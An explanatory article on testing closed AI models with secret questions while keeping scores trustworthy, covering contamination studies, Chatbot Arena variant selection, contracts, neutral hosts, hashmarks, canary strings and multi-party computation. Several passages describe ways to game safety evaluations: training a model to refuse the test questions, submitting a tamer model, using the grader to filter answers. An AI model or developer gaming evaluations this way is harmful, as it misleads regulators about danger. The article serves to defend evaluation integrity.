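# Confidential evaluation of AI systems: hiding test questions while keeping the results verifiable

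## What does confidential evaluation hide, and from whom?

Confidential evaluation means testing an AI model while keeping the test secret from the model's owner, the model secret from the tester, or both. The need arises with closed models, whose makers let people send them questions over the internet but do not release the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine the model's answers. A tester without the weights must send the questions to wherever the weights are.

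Suppose a government institute has written 500 questions about a dangerous subject, such as culturing pathogens, and has published none of them. It wants to know how much a company's newest model would help someone with bad intentions. The model runs only on the company's servers, so the institute has to send all 500 questions there in readable form to get a score. The institute cannot check what happens to them afterward.

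The institute could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but then the company would have to hand over the weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from Google, the privacy-software group OpenMined and several evaluation bodies, notes that some evaluators, mostly people with close ties to the model's owner, get direct access to weights for work such as inspecting a model's internal activations. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the same choice from Google DeepMind's side, where either the evaluator risks its questions or the owner risks its intellectual property.

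### The parties and their aims

The institute is the *evaluator*. It owns the *test inputs*, meaning the prompts, files, tasks and answer key. The company is the *model owner*, which holds the weights and the inference code that runs them. The *operator* runs the machines. It may be the company itself or a cloud firm the company rents from, whose engineers could also look at the questions. Ministers, customers and rival companies rely on the score but never have access to the test or the model.

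Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a Microsoft Research system for running private benchmarks, give a notation that makes the separate aims easy to see. Write M for the model's architecture, w for its weights, x₁ to xₜ for the questions and l₁ to lₜ for the right answers. The model's answer to question i is M(w, xᵢ). Let zᵢ be 1 if that answer matches lᵢ and 0 if it does not. Then

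score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₜ) / t

Secrecy of the test inputs means the model owner and the operator learn nothing about the x's and l's. Secrecy of the model means the evaluator learns nothing about w, and often nothing about M either. Integrity of the result means the published number is this sum, computed with the stated weights on the stated questions. Trask and colleagues call integrity "veracity", and they worry about an operator who pretends to run the requested program but runs a different one and sends back false results.

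A system can achieve any one of these aims without the others. Suppose the institute loads its questions and the company loads a model into a perfectly sealed machine that neither can look inside. If the company loads a tamer model than the one it sells, both secrets are safe, but the score is for a model that nobody uses. When a published test is run on a model whose weights anyone can download, nothing is secret, but integrity is excellent because any sceptic can repeat the run and compare the score.

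Rajore and colleagues sort the existing arrangements by whom the parties have to trust:

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who holds the weights | Whose honesty the score rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator queries the owner's servers | Evaluator, model owner, operator | Model owner, operator | Model owner and evaluator |
| Evaluator downloads an open-weight model | Evaluator | Anyone | Evaluator |
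| A third party hosts both | Evaluator, third party | Model owner, third party | Third party |

Their software also supports two arrangements that don't need such a trusted party. One uses an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment that the machine's operator cannot read, and the other uses cryptography alone.

All of this concerns secrecy from people, not from the model being tested. Rajore and colleagues write that private benchmarking "ensures that the model never sees the test dataset", but this can only be true of training, because the model has to read every question to answer it. Whether the model can tell that it is being tested is a separate problem.

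### Contamination

The most common reason for hiding a test is to prevent *contamination*, which happens when test inputs, or variants of them, reach a model's training data before the test. Even a translation can be such a variant. Rajore and colleagues point to benchmarks translated from English, where a model trained on the English version may be able to recover the answers in the other language.

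Researchers can leak test questions to a model's developer without intending to. For *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues collected 255 papers from ChatGPT's first year and checked how researchers had accessed the model in the 212 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of those papers (about 42%), they had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. Balloccu and colleagues did not count use of the API, the interface through which programs query a model, as a leak because its terms ruled out such training. In the 90 papers, researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

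That figure is an estimate of how much data OpenAI could have trained on. Balloccu and colleagues could not see OpenAI's training data, and where a paper did not mention sampling, they assumed that the team had sent the whole dataset. Only 5.6% of the samples came from portions marked as test or development data; nearly all the rest came from datasets that the survey did not divide into portions. The survey's more lasting point is that questions can help train a model even without their answers. A researcher testing a chat model sends each question with instructions for solving it, and Balloccu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on this kind of text improved a model even though the right answers were missing. Withholding the answer key therefore does not protect the institute's test.

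Showing that a test did reach the training data is harder, since model owners seldom publish that data. To look for leakage, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT reword two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and measured how much better each of 31 models predicted the original wording than the new one. About half of the models showed signs of training on the benchmarks' *training* portions, which is acceptable if the owner discloses it. The evidence of training on test questions is thinner. The small model Qwen-1.8B correctly completed every five-token stretch sampled from 223 problems in the GSM8K training set and 25 in the MATH test set. Trask and colleagues cite this study for "strong evidence" of leakage in roughly half of the models, which a reader could easily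 take to mean leaked tests. The five-token check also failed to detect that Aquila2-34B had accidentally trained on the entire GSM8K test set, apparently because the model had learned the problems in another format.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a leak raises a score. They trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed close to those of a clean model up to 10 copies, then jumped to the maximum at about 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When they reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the whole gain disappeared at every model size, because the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics from them.

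A hundred copies is a lot, though. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments), so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the training text for the largest of these models and about a fifth for the smallest. An accidental leak would make up a far smaller share of the trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on additional fresh text weakened the effect. Still, a single copy was enough to bring most models' prediction error on the test solutions below the lowest error that the fitted curves gave for clean data with any amount of computing. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the thresholds may shift at scale, so the figure of 100 copies should not be assumed to hold for frontier models.

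Contamination can inflate scores without changing which model comes out ahead. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared accuracy on original and reworded test items. They first calibrated the method on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. A leaked test set added about 19 percentage points, while models trained only on the legitimate training portion showed no effect. They then ranked 47 public models on the original items and again on the reworded ones. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Contamination apparently affected these models about equally, so it barely changed their order.

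That result is only partly reassuring, because the 47 models are from the now-old generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and because the institute with the 500 questions isn't ranking models. It wants to know whether one model crosses a danger threshold, so an inflated score gives it a wrong answer even if every other model's score is inflated too.

On newer models the contamination looks much less even. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), from GAIR, a laboratory that also took part in the 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, tested four base models (models before any chat training). The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing past the answer, and checked whether it wrote out *other* test items that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the reference solutions,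 and 85% of the science quiz OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, DeepSeek's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 1.5 points and ERNIE's by 16.6, which took ERNIE from first to last of the four. The correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some memorised items anyway. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to under 4, which is surely below its real ability. Even so, a gap this wide between models is the kind of uneven contamination that Xiao and Cheng found to be rare.

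The GAIR researchers also repeated an earlier audit of Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model that works through computer tasks on its own. One task asked for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges that the hidden grading script checked. An automatic judge counted 9 of 63 tasks on which the model stated such hidden rules while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

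Owners have begun to retire tests for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the company's own benchmark of software tasks "increasingly contaminated" 18 months after OpenAI published it.

### Tuning to the test, and questions that are dangerous in themselves

A model's owner can raise its score without any test item entering the training data, by training on similar material or by fitting the model to the grader's habits. The GAIR researchers looked for this with MaxxBench, a set of 89 programming tasks taken from an existing benchmark, with slight changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may come from added difficulty. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording HellaSwag,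 a test of plausible sentence endings, lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points, and the MaxxBench comparison includes no clean model that could be used to measure this effect.

Hiding the questions makes it harder to tune a model to a test but does not prevent it. Trask and colleagues describe a frontier laboratory that tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of anonymous models, and then published the best scorer. This kind of selection requires only the scores, because the highest of 27 noisy scores usually overstates that variant's true performance. A model's owner who can retake a test at will can therefore inflate the result even if the evaluator hides every question.

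A leak could distort the institute's results in either direction. If the questions end up in ordinary training data together with good answers, the model will look more capable than it is. If the company trains the model to refuse those 500 questions, the model will look safer than it is, because it might still fully answer other questions on the same subject.

Some questions would need to be kept secret even if no model ever trained on them. A well-made question about pathogens shows a reader which step is difficult, and the answer key shows how to get past it. The industry consortium MLCommons keeps a reserve set of prompts that no model has ever processed for its safety benchmark AILuminate. The prompts cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, among others, and the suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure terms. Isaac and colleagues say secrecy is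 particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. A promise not to train on the questions doesn't protect classified material, because the harm is done once someone without clearance can read it.

### Why an encrypted connection is not enough

Every web connection to a commercial model is already encrypted, so readers may wonder why hiding test questions is still a problem. Explaining why requires a few basic cryptographic tools, which the more elaborate methods also use.

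A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns any file, whether a one-line question or the complete weights of a model, into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash, or to work out a file from its hash alone. But someone who suspects that a file holds one of ten known questions can check by hashing all ten and comparing the results.

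*Public-key encryption* uses a public key, which the institute publishes, and a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. A *digital signature* also uses a key pair. The signer combines the private key with the hash of a document to produce a value that anyone can check against the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this document, but not that the document is true.

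*TLS* (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, combines these tools. The server presents a certificate, signed by an authority the browser trusts, which states that a certain public key belongs to a certain web address. The browser and server then agree on a fresh secret key and encrypt all further traffic with it.

When the institute sends its first question over TLS, its internet provider and anyone tapping the line see only scrambled bytes. But the encryption ends at the company's server, which decrypts the question because an ordinary model can't do anything useful with ciphertext. The question then sits in the machine's memory as plain text, where the operator's staff or software can copy it into a log, a filter for abusive requests, or a collection of text for the next training run. Xu and colleagues warned evaluators in 2024 that a provider could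 use test data submitted through an API for further training. The company may have promised to log nothing, and may well keep its word, but TLS cannot enforce that promise. TLS protects the question from eavesdroppers, but the institute needs to hide it from the company that receives it.

TLS does not help with integrity either. The certificate shows that the server belongs to the company, but it contains no hash of the model's weights. The institute therefore cannot tell whether the answers it received came from the model that customers use, an earlier version, or one to which the company had added a filter for the evaluation.

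## How well can a test be protected by contracts, neutral hosts and disguise?

The easiest way for the institute to protect its 500 questions is with a contract. The company signs an agreement about what it may do with the questions, and the institute then sends them to the company's API as any customer would.

A *no-training agreement* forbids the company to train models on the questions. The company may still keep them in its logs, and it may train on them by accident. Rajore and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning company can find it hard to recognise test questions and filter them out of its training data. A *no-logging agreement* goes further by requiring the company to delete each question once the model has replied, so that none are left to end up in later training data. Companies have a reason to resist this, because they use logs to catch abuse, and they look for questions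 on subjects such as culturing pathogens.

Under either agreement, the institute has to trust the company, and any cloud firm it rents from, to be honest and careful. If the company breaks the agreement, the institute may notice only when a later model does suspiciously well, and even then it would struggle to prove where the leak occurred.

### Tests that rely on the owner's word

MLCommons depends on such promises whenever it tests a closed model with AILuminate, its safety benchmark. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe two sets of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, which MLCommons drew at random from the same pool. Developers use the practice set to find faults in their models, and MLCommons grades the models on the official set, which it keeps confidential. Because the sets are so alike, a model over-tuned to the practice prompts should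 do noticeably worse on the official ones. Ghosh and colleagues say that only a tenth of the practice set is openly published and that the rest is available on request, although MLCommons calls all 12,000 prompts public on its website.

This keeps the official prompts off the web, but the owner of a closed model still receives them during the test. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the many ways the benchmark could fail. One countermeasure they give is to verify with the owner's engineers that they will not record the prompts, and it counts as applied only if *all* of the engineering staff have confirmed this. The standard is demanding, but a single engineer with access to the logs could leak the test.

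MLCommons also hides its grader, a group of language models that judge whether an answer is safe. A developer with a copy of the grader could use it to filter its model's answers and get a perfect score for a system that was still unsafe. MLCommons also doesn't run the test on demand, so developers can't keep retaking it.

Developers may not tune a model to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively, and any system they advertise with a grade must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. The penalties are mostly reputational. Offenders can lose the right to use the benchmark's trademarks or be permanently banned. MLCommons checks compliance partly through periodic declarations from the developers, so enforcement depends partly on trusting them.

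ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle tests of general reasoning, acknowledges in the names of its test sets that a promise gives only limited protection. It tests commercial models over their APIs on a set it calls "semi-private" because every such test shows the puzzles to the model's owner. It has kept a separate private set for a contest in which entrants hand over their programs, which then run without an internet connection.

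FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how a model owner can get access to a test by paying for it. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns all 300 and has access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising at the time. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch conceded that it should have been more open with them.

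Epoch can use the 50 held-back solutions to check whether a model learned the other 250 in training, because such a model should do better on those 250 problems than on the 50. But 50 problems is a small sample. For a model that solves about half of each group, the standard error of the difference is nearly 8 percentage points, so the gap would have to reach about 15 points before Epoch could be confident that it wasn't due to chance. The comparison also works only if the two groups are equally hard. And because OpenAI receives the statements of the 50 problems, it could ask mathematicians, or a stronger model, to solve them.

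OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The version released in June 2026 has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. To produce it, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the old set. Secrecy probably makes such errors last longer, since few people can read a hidden question and notice that the answer is wrong. By contrast, for a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch offers paid access to the programs that check solutions and commits on that collection's *FrontierMath* page to grant it "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity".

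### Moving the model instead of the questions

An evaluator that can run the model on its own machines doesn't need a promise from the model's owner, because the owner never receives the questions. Rajore and colleagues give the example of the data company Scale, which keeps a private benchmark and can run it on any open-weight model, such as Llama 2. But everyone who reads the score has to trust Scale, because nobody else can repeat the run. If Scale set the model up badly or favoured a client, outsiders couldn't tell.

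A neutral host receives both the model and the test, runs the model on the test and reports only the result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face-recognition software this way. Developers send NIST compiled software, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. NIST runs it on its own machines, using photographs that the developers never see. Many of these, including visa photographs and police mugshots, come from other government agencies, so NIST acts as an intermediary between the agencies and the developers.

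The pictures stay secret as long as NIST prevents the software from sending anything out. The developers' secrets are somewhat less safe, because a determined host could reverse-engineer the compiled program. The developers have to trust NIST not to try, and both sides have to trust it to report the scores honestly.

It would be harder to do the same with a frontier language model. The owner may have built the software that runs the model around its own data centres, and the host would have to reproduce that setup. The host would also become an obvious target for thieves, since it would hold several companies' weights alongside classified questions, and it has no simple way to prove afterwards that it has deleted them. File size is a smaller obstacle. When Rajore and colleagues ran the small model Llama2-7B on a trusted third party's machine, the model and test together took up about 25.5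 gigabytes and had to be sent only once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up about 2,000 gigabytes, which a data centre can easily copy.

The model could instead stay in its owner's data centre, where an inspector whom both sides trust would set up the test and delete the logs afterwards. That avoids moving the weights, but the inspector would need to know the owner's machines well enough to notice if one of them kept a copy of the questions.

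### Choosing which score to publish

Meta tested 27 private variants on the voting site Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that process images. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected about 5,800 of the site's contests between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies the unreleased models belonged to. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they never released.

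Arena's score estimates a model's skill from the votes, so it always contains some luck. Write β̂ₖ for the measured score of variant k. An owner who tests N variants and publishes the best one reports

β̂_best = max(β̂₁, β̂₂, …, β̂_N)

If the variants are equally good and N is at least 2, the expected value of this maximum is higher than their true score. If the measured scores follow a bell curve around the true score with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will be about 1.5σ too high on average, the best of 27 about 2σ and the best of 50 about 2.25σ. Going from 10 variants to 50 adds little, and the size of the distortion depends mostly on σ.

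The two sides disagree about σ. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent results from their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. Arena, which runs the site, replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead means winning less than 52%.

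Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at the AI company Cohere, also tried it on the live site. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, roughly 20 points on each score, overlap. They do, but the complaint still stands, because an owner who picks the best score is exploiting this noise. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and Arena argues reasonably that a good test should help companies find their best model.

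Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard that Arena runs. Singh and colleagues also never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so their study can't show how much selection raised Meta's published score. They did establish that the site let companies select among variants, and it still does. Under the policy of April 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, owners may test several variants before release. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have arrived, and those votes should reduce the effect of luck. Arena also shares conversation data with the owners of unreleased models, so its prompts are hardly secret, but selection would work just as well with secret prompts.

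The institute can't rely on fresh votes to correct its result. If it lets the company submit 27 variants and publish one score, the company can pick the variant that looked least dangerous on those 500 questions. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every result permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. The institute could write similar terms into its agreement and require the company to release the version it submitted.

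### Hiding the test in ordinary traffic

An evaluator that doesn't trust the owner's promises can try to hide that it is running a test. The institute could open accounts under names not linked to it and spread its questions over several weeks. The company would still receive all 500 questions, but it wouldn't know that they belonged together or that anyone would mark the answers. This also helps with integrity, because a company that can't recognise the tester can't give it a model made to behave better than the one its other customers use.

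The institute's network address could still give it away, and a relay can hide that. Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard published in 2024, splits the knowledge between two servers:

1. The institute encrypts its question with the public key of a gateway that stands in front of the model, and sends the result to a relay run by another organisation.
2. The relay sees the institute's address but can't read the question. It passes the encrypted question on from its own address.
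3. The gateway decrypts the question and gives it to the model without learning who asked. The answer returns by the same route.

If the operators of the relay and the gateway compare records, they can match the question to the institute. The company also has to offer such a gateway, and it will want to be paid. An ordinary API key identifies the customer with every request, so the institute would need prepaid credit that isn't tied to its name.

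The bigger weakness is that the questions are conspicuous, because few customers ask hundreds of expert questions about pathogens. The company's abuse filters may block the accounts before the test ends. If the company offers its most capable models only to customers who prove their identity, the disguise fails. Using false names may also breach the terms of service, which is awkward for a government body.

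*Decoys* are extra questions that the institute sends to conceal the real ones. If it mixes 9,500 decoys with its 500 questions, someone who picks one at random has a 5% chance of finding a real one, but the test costs 20 times as much to run. The decoys have to resemble the real questions, because a simple topic filter could separate questions about pathogens from questions about cookery. Writing 9,500 plausible questions about pathogens would be expensive, and some of them might be dangerous.

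Decoys may slow down a curious employee, but they offer no protection against contamination. A company that trains on its logs doesn't need to find the 500 real questions, because it can train on all 10,000. (Making test questions look natural to the *model* is a separate problem.)

### Publishing the answers as hashes

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, instead proposes publishing the questions and hiding only the answers. A model's owner can then run the test privately, without sending anything to the evaluator or handing over any weights.

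Several experts each write questions and answers on a sensitive subject. They hash every answer together with its question and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes each question to the other experts, who answer it if they can and return hashes of their own. Matching hashes mean that the experts agree. The auditor discards questions that drew too few answers or conflicting ones, and publishes the rest with the agreed hashes. The auditor never sees an answer in readable form. A model's owner marks the model's answer by hashing it in the same way and checking whether the result matches the published hash.

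The answers have to be short and exact, because changing one character changes the whole hash. The standard name of a chemical would work, but not a paragraph explaining a laboratory method. But short answers are easier to guess.

For example, a hashmark for the harmless question "Which chemical element has the highest melting point?" would contain the question and the hash of the question combined with "tungsten". Someone who doesn't know the answer can hash the question with each of the 118 element names until the result matches the published hash. With an ordinary function such as SHA-256, this takes a fraction of a second.

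Bricman therefore uses a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. An owner who wants to check a single answer hardly notices the delay, but an attacker has to wait a minute for every wrong guess. These are the times needed to try every candidate:

| Kind of answer | Candidates | One core | 100 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
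| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| A chemical element | 118 | 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| A name from a list of 100,000 chemicals | 100,000 | 69 days | 17 hours |
| 12 random letters | about 10¹⁷ | 180 billion years | 1.8 billion years |

On average, the attacker finds the answer halfway through the list. Including the question in the hash also helps, because the attacker can't reuse work from one question on another. If 500 questions all had chemical elements as answers and the experts had hashed only the answers, the attacker could reveal them all with one table of 118 hashes, which takes two hours to compute. With the question included, the attacker has to hash the elements again for each question, and the full search takes one core 41 days.

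An attacker can guess much faster by asking a language model for its 100 most likely answers and trying only those. If the right chemical is among them, the search takes at most 100 minutes instead of 69 days. Bricman accepts that slow hashing is the only real defence his design has against this. He replies that a model which ranks the right answer so highly already has part of the knowledge, and that the aim is to make the search take more effort than other ways of finding out. That seems fair for a model that needs three guesses, but less convincing for one that needs a hundred, because the attacker can then use the hashmark to find out which of a hundred half-informed guesses is true.

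A more basic objection is that everyone can read the questions. The company could train a model to refuse them, or pay experts to answer them and train on the answers. For dangerous subjects, would-be attackers could also learn from the questions what specialists worry about. Bricman cites a report on al-Qaeda's files, according to which the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how easy they were to make.

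Bricman considers several ways around this. The experts could add less important questions as decoys, so that an attacker wastes effort on them. But this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and fail every important one, or score 10% and get all of them right. An institute that marks the answers itself avoids this problem, since it knows which questions to count. The questions could also appear in stages, with the right answers to one batch forming the key that decrypts the next. Readers who fail the first stage would then never see the later questions, though the first batch would attract more attention. Bricman also considers rewriting questions so that a model can understand them but a person can't, but notes that a model could probably translate them back.

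None of these would satisfy the institute, whose questions are sensitive even without the answers. A hashmark also can't stop an owner from lying about its score. Bricman says the method is useful only to parties who want to know what their own models can do.

### Canary strings

A *canary string* is a long random code that a test's author puts in every file of the test. Because the code appears nowhere else, a developer can search its training data for the code and remove any files that contain it. This works only if the developer wants to keep the test out of the data.

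The code can also reveal a leak after training. Suppose it has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The evaluator gives a model the first 16 and asks it to continue. A model that wasn't trained on the code would have about one chance in 18 billion billion of producing the other 16. A correct continuation is therefore almost conclusive evidence that the code was in the training data. It doesn't prove that the test questions were there too, because people sometimes quote such codes when discussing a benchmark.

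A model's failure to complete a canary code is very weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the test questions. Anyone who copies the questions can leave the code out, deliberately or by accident, and a translated or reworded version is likely to lose it. The model may also have read the code without memorising it. Sending the code with each question over an API can do harm, because the company can use it to identify exactly which requests belong to the test.

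Ghosh and colleagues report that AILuminate's designers considered canaries but had not adopted them in version 1.0. MLCommons instead adds new prompts from time to time and compares models' results on the old and new ones. If a model does much better on the old prompts, those prompts have probably leaked. Like a canary, this comparison detects a leak only after a model has trained on the prompts, and the evaluator then has to replace them.

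## Can a model answer questions that stay encrypted?

A company can run its model on the institute's 500 questions without being able to read them. This is possible because a language model first turns text into lists of numbers and then does only arithmetic on them. In *secure multi-party computation*, the institute and the company each hold a random-looking piece of every number and run the model together. In *homomorphic encryption*, the company does the work alone on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer, which only the institute can decrypt.

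### Multiplying numbers that neither side can see

Suppose one of the numbers in a question is 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 97, so 96 + 1 = 0. The institute picks a random number, 41, and keeps it. It sends the company 61. Since 41 + 61 = 102, which is 5 more than 97, the two *shares* add up to 5. The company can't work out the 5 from its 61, because each possible value from 0 to 96 matches exactly one share the institute could hold, and all those shares are equally likely. Real systems wrap around at a much larger number, such as 2⁶⁴, and scale fractions up to whole numbers.

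The company splits its weights in the same way. If one weight is 3, it can keep 80 and send the institute 20.

Addition takes almost no work because neither side has to send a message. To add 3 and 5, the institute adds its own shares (20 + 41 = 61) and the company adds its own (80 + 61 = 141, which wraps around to 44). The new shares, 61 and 44, add up to 105, which wraps around to 8.

Multiplication is harder, because the full product includes terms such as the company's 80 times the institute's 41, which neither can compute alone. The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers and their product. Somebody prepares the triple in advance and splits it into shares, so neither party knows the numbers themselves. With the triple (7, 11, 77), the multiplication works like this:

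1. Each party subtracts its share of 7 from its share of the weight. They exchange the results, which add up to 3 − 7 = −4.
2. They do the same with 11 and the input, and get 5 − 11 = −6.
3. The weight is therefore 7 − 4 and the input is 11 − 6, so their product is 77 − (4 × 11) − (6 × 7) + (4 × 6) = 77 − 44 − 42 + 24 = 15.

The parties can safely reveal −4 and −6 to each other, because they don't know the random 7 and 11 behind them. In the last step, each party puts its own shares of 77, 11 and 7 into the formula, and one of them adds the 24. These are all the shares in the example:

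| Number | Institute's share | Company's share | Sum, wrapped at 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 41 | 61 | 5 |
| Weight | 20 | 80 | 3 |
| First random number | 30 | 74 | 7 |
| Second random number | 50 | 58 | 11 |
| Their product | 12 | 65 | 77 |
| Result | 44 | 68 | 15 |

The parties need a new random number to hide each weight. If they used the same one for two weights, the difference between the revealed numbers would equal the difference between the weights. A large model therefore needs an enormous supply of random numbers. In *PermLLM* (2024), a system for running language models privately, a third party prepares these numbers before the computation and takes no part afterward. It must not share what it knows with either side.

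Under the definition in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), no party learns anything about the others' inputs beyond what the output reveals. If the output let the company read the model's answers, the company could guess most of the questions. The two sides can instead mark the answers while they are still in shares and reveal only the score.

### Why softmax is expensive

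Language models also use functions that aren't made of additions and multiplications. A model uses *softmax*, for example, to decide how much attention to pay to each earlier word. It turns a list of scores x₁ to xₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

This requires exponentials and a division. Programs usually also find the largest score first, to keep the exponentials from getting too big. Even comparing two numbers is hard with shares, because one share doesn't reveal whether the number behind it is large or small. The parties have to run a longer protocol to compare them, often with several rounds of messages, and they have to do this at every layer of the model.

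Most systems replace these functions with polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) note in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that this worsens the model's results and still takes more computation than computing the functions directly.

### The TRUCE experiment

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues measured the overhead of these methods. They used TRUCE to run four models on cloud machines, each with one Nvidia H100, a processor (GPU) that data centres use for AI. They ran each model on unencrypted data, inside an enclave, and under secure multi-party computation. For multi-party computation, they used two machines, one for each party, connected by a 24-gigabit-per-second link.

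| Model and test | In the clear | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Slowdown | Traffic per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, film-review sentiment | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.32 s | 965× | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata, reasoning in Indian languages | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.16 s | 1,460× | 15 GB |
| Llama2-7B, last word of a passage | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s | 12.27 s | 230× | 39 GB |
| VGG16, image recognition | 0.0006 s | 0.0006 s | 0.33 s | 600× | 0.3 GB |

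The slowdown and traffic columns follow from the published totals. For Llama2-7B, the two machines would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes over the test's 5,153 samples. The test would take under 5 minutes without encryption and about 17.5 hours under multi-party computation. The enclave adds only about 1% to the unencrypted time.

Much of the 12.27 seconds is probably spent moving data. The link carries 3 gigabytes a second in each direction, so 39 gigabytes would take at least 6.4 seconds even if the traffic were split evenly between the two directions. Over a 1-gigabit office connection, the same sample would take more than two and a half minutes. An institute using this method would do best to rent a machine close to the company's.

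The language-model times are averages over ten samples of 100 tokens each. Llama2-7B couldn't generate 100 tokens on an H100 in 0.053 seconds, so in each sample the model almost certainly read 100 tokens and predicted one. This is enough for a multiple-choice test, and the institute could ask Llama2-7B 500 such questions in less than two hours. If the questions needed written answers, the parties would have to repeat much of the computation for every token of the answer.

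Rajore and colleagues call these costs "tractable", but the costs depend on two assumptions. The first is that both sides know the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret along with the weights. The second is that both sides follow the protocol, although they may try to learn from the messages they receive. Rajore and colleagues mention systems that don't need the second assumption, but say the most efficient ones rely on it.

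Even a company that followed the protocol could enter the weights of a safer model, because the institute would see only random-looking shares. The institute also couldn't disguise the test as ordinary traffic, since no ordinary customer connects this way.

TRUCE was already a large improvement on earlier work. *PUMA* (2023) advertised private inference on the similar model LLaMA-7B "in five minutes". According to *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of ways to check AI services, five minutes was the time needed to generate a single token, with three parties instead of two. The overview also notes that most tests of such systems still stop at models about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model. On BERT-large, *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the running time by about a quarter compared with SIGMA, the multi-party software that Rajore and colleagues used.

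### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the institute encrypts a question and sends it to the company, the company runs the model on the ciphertext, and the institute decrypts the answer. The parties don't have to exchange messages throughout the computation.

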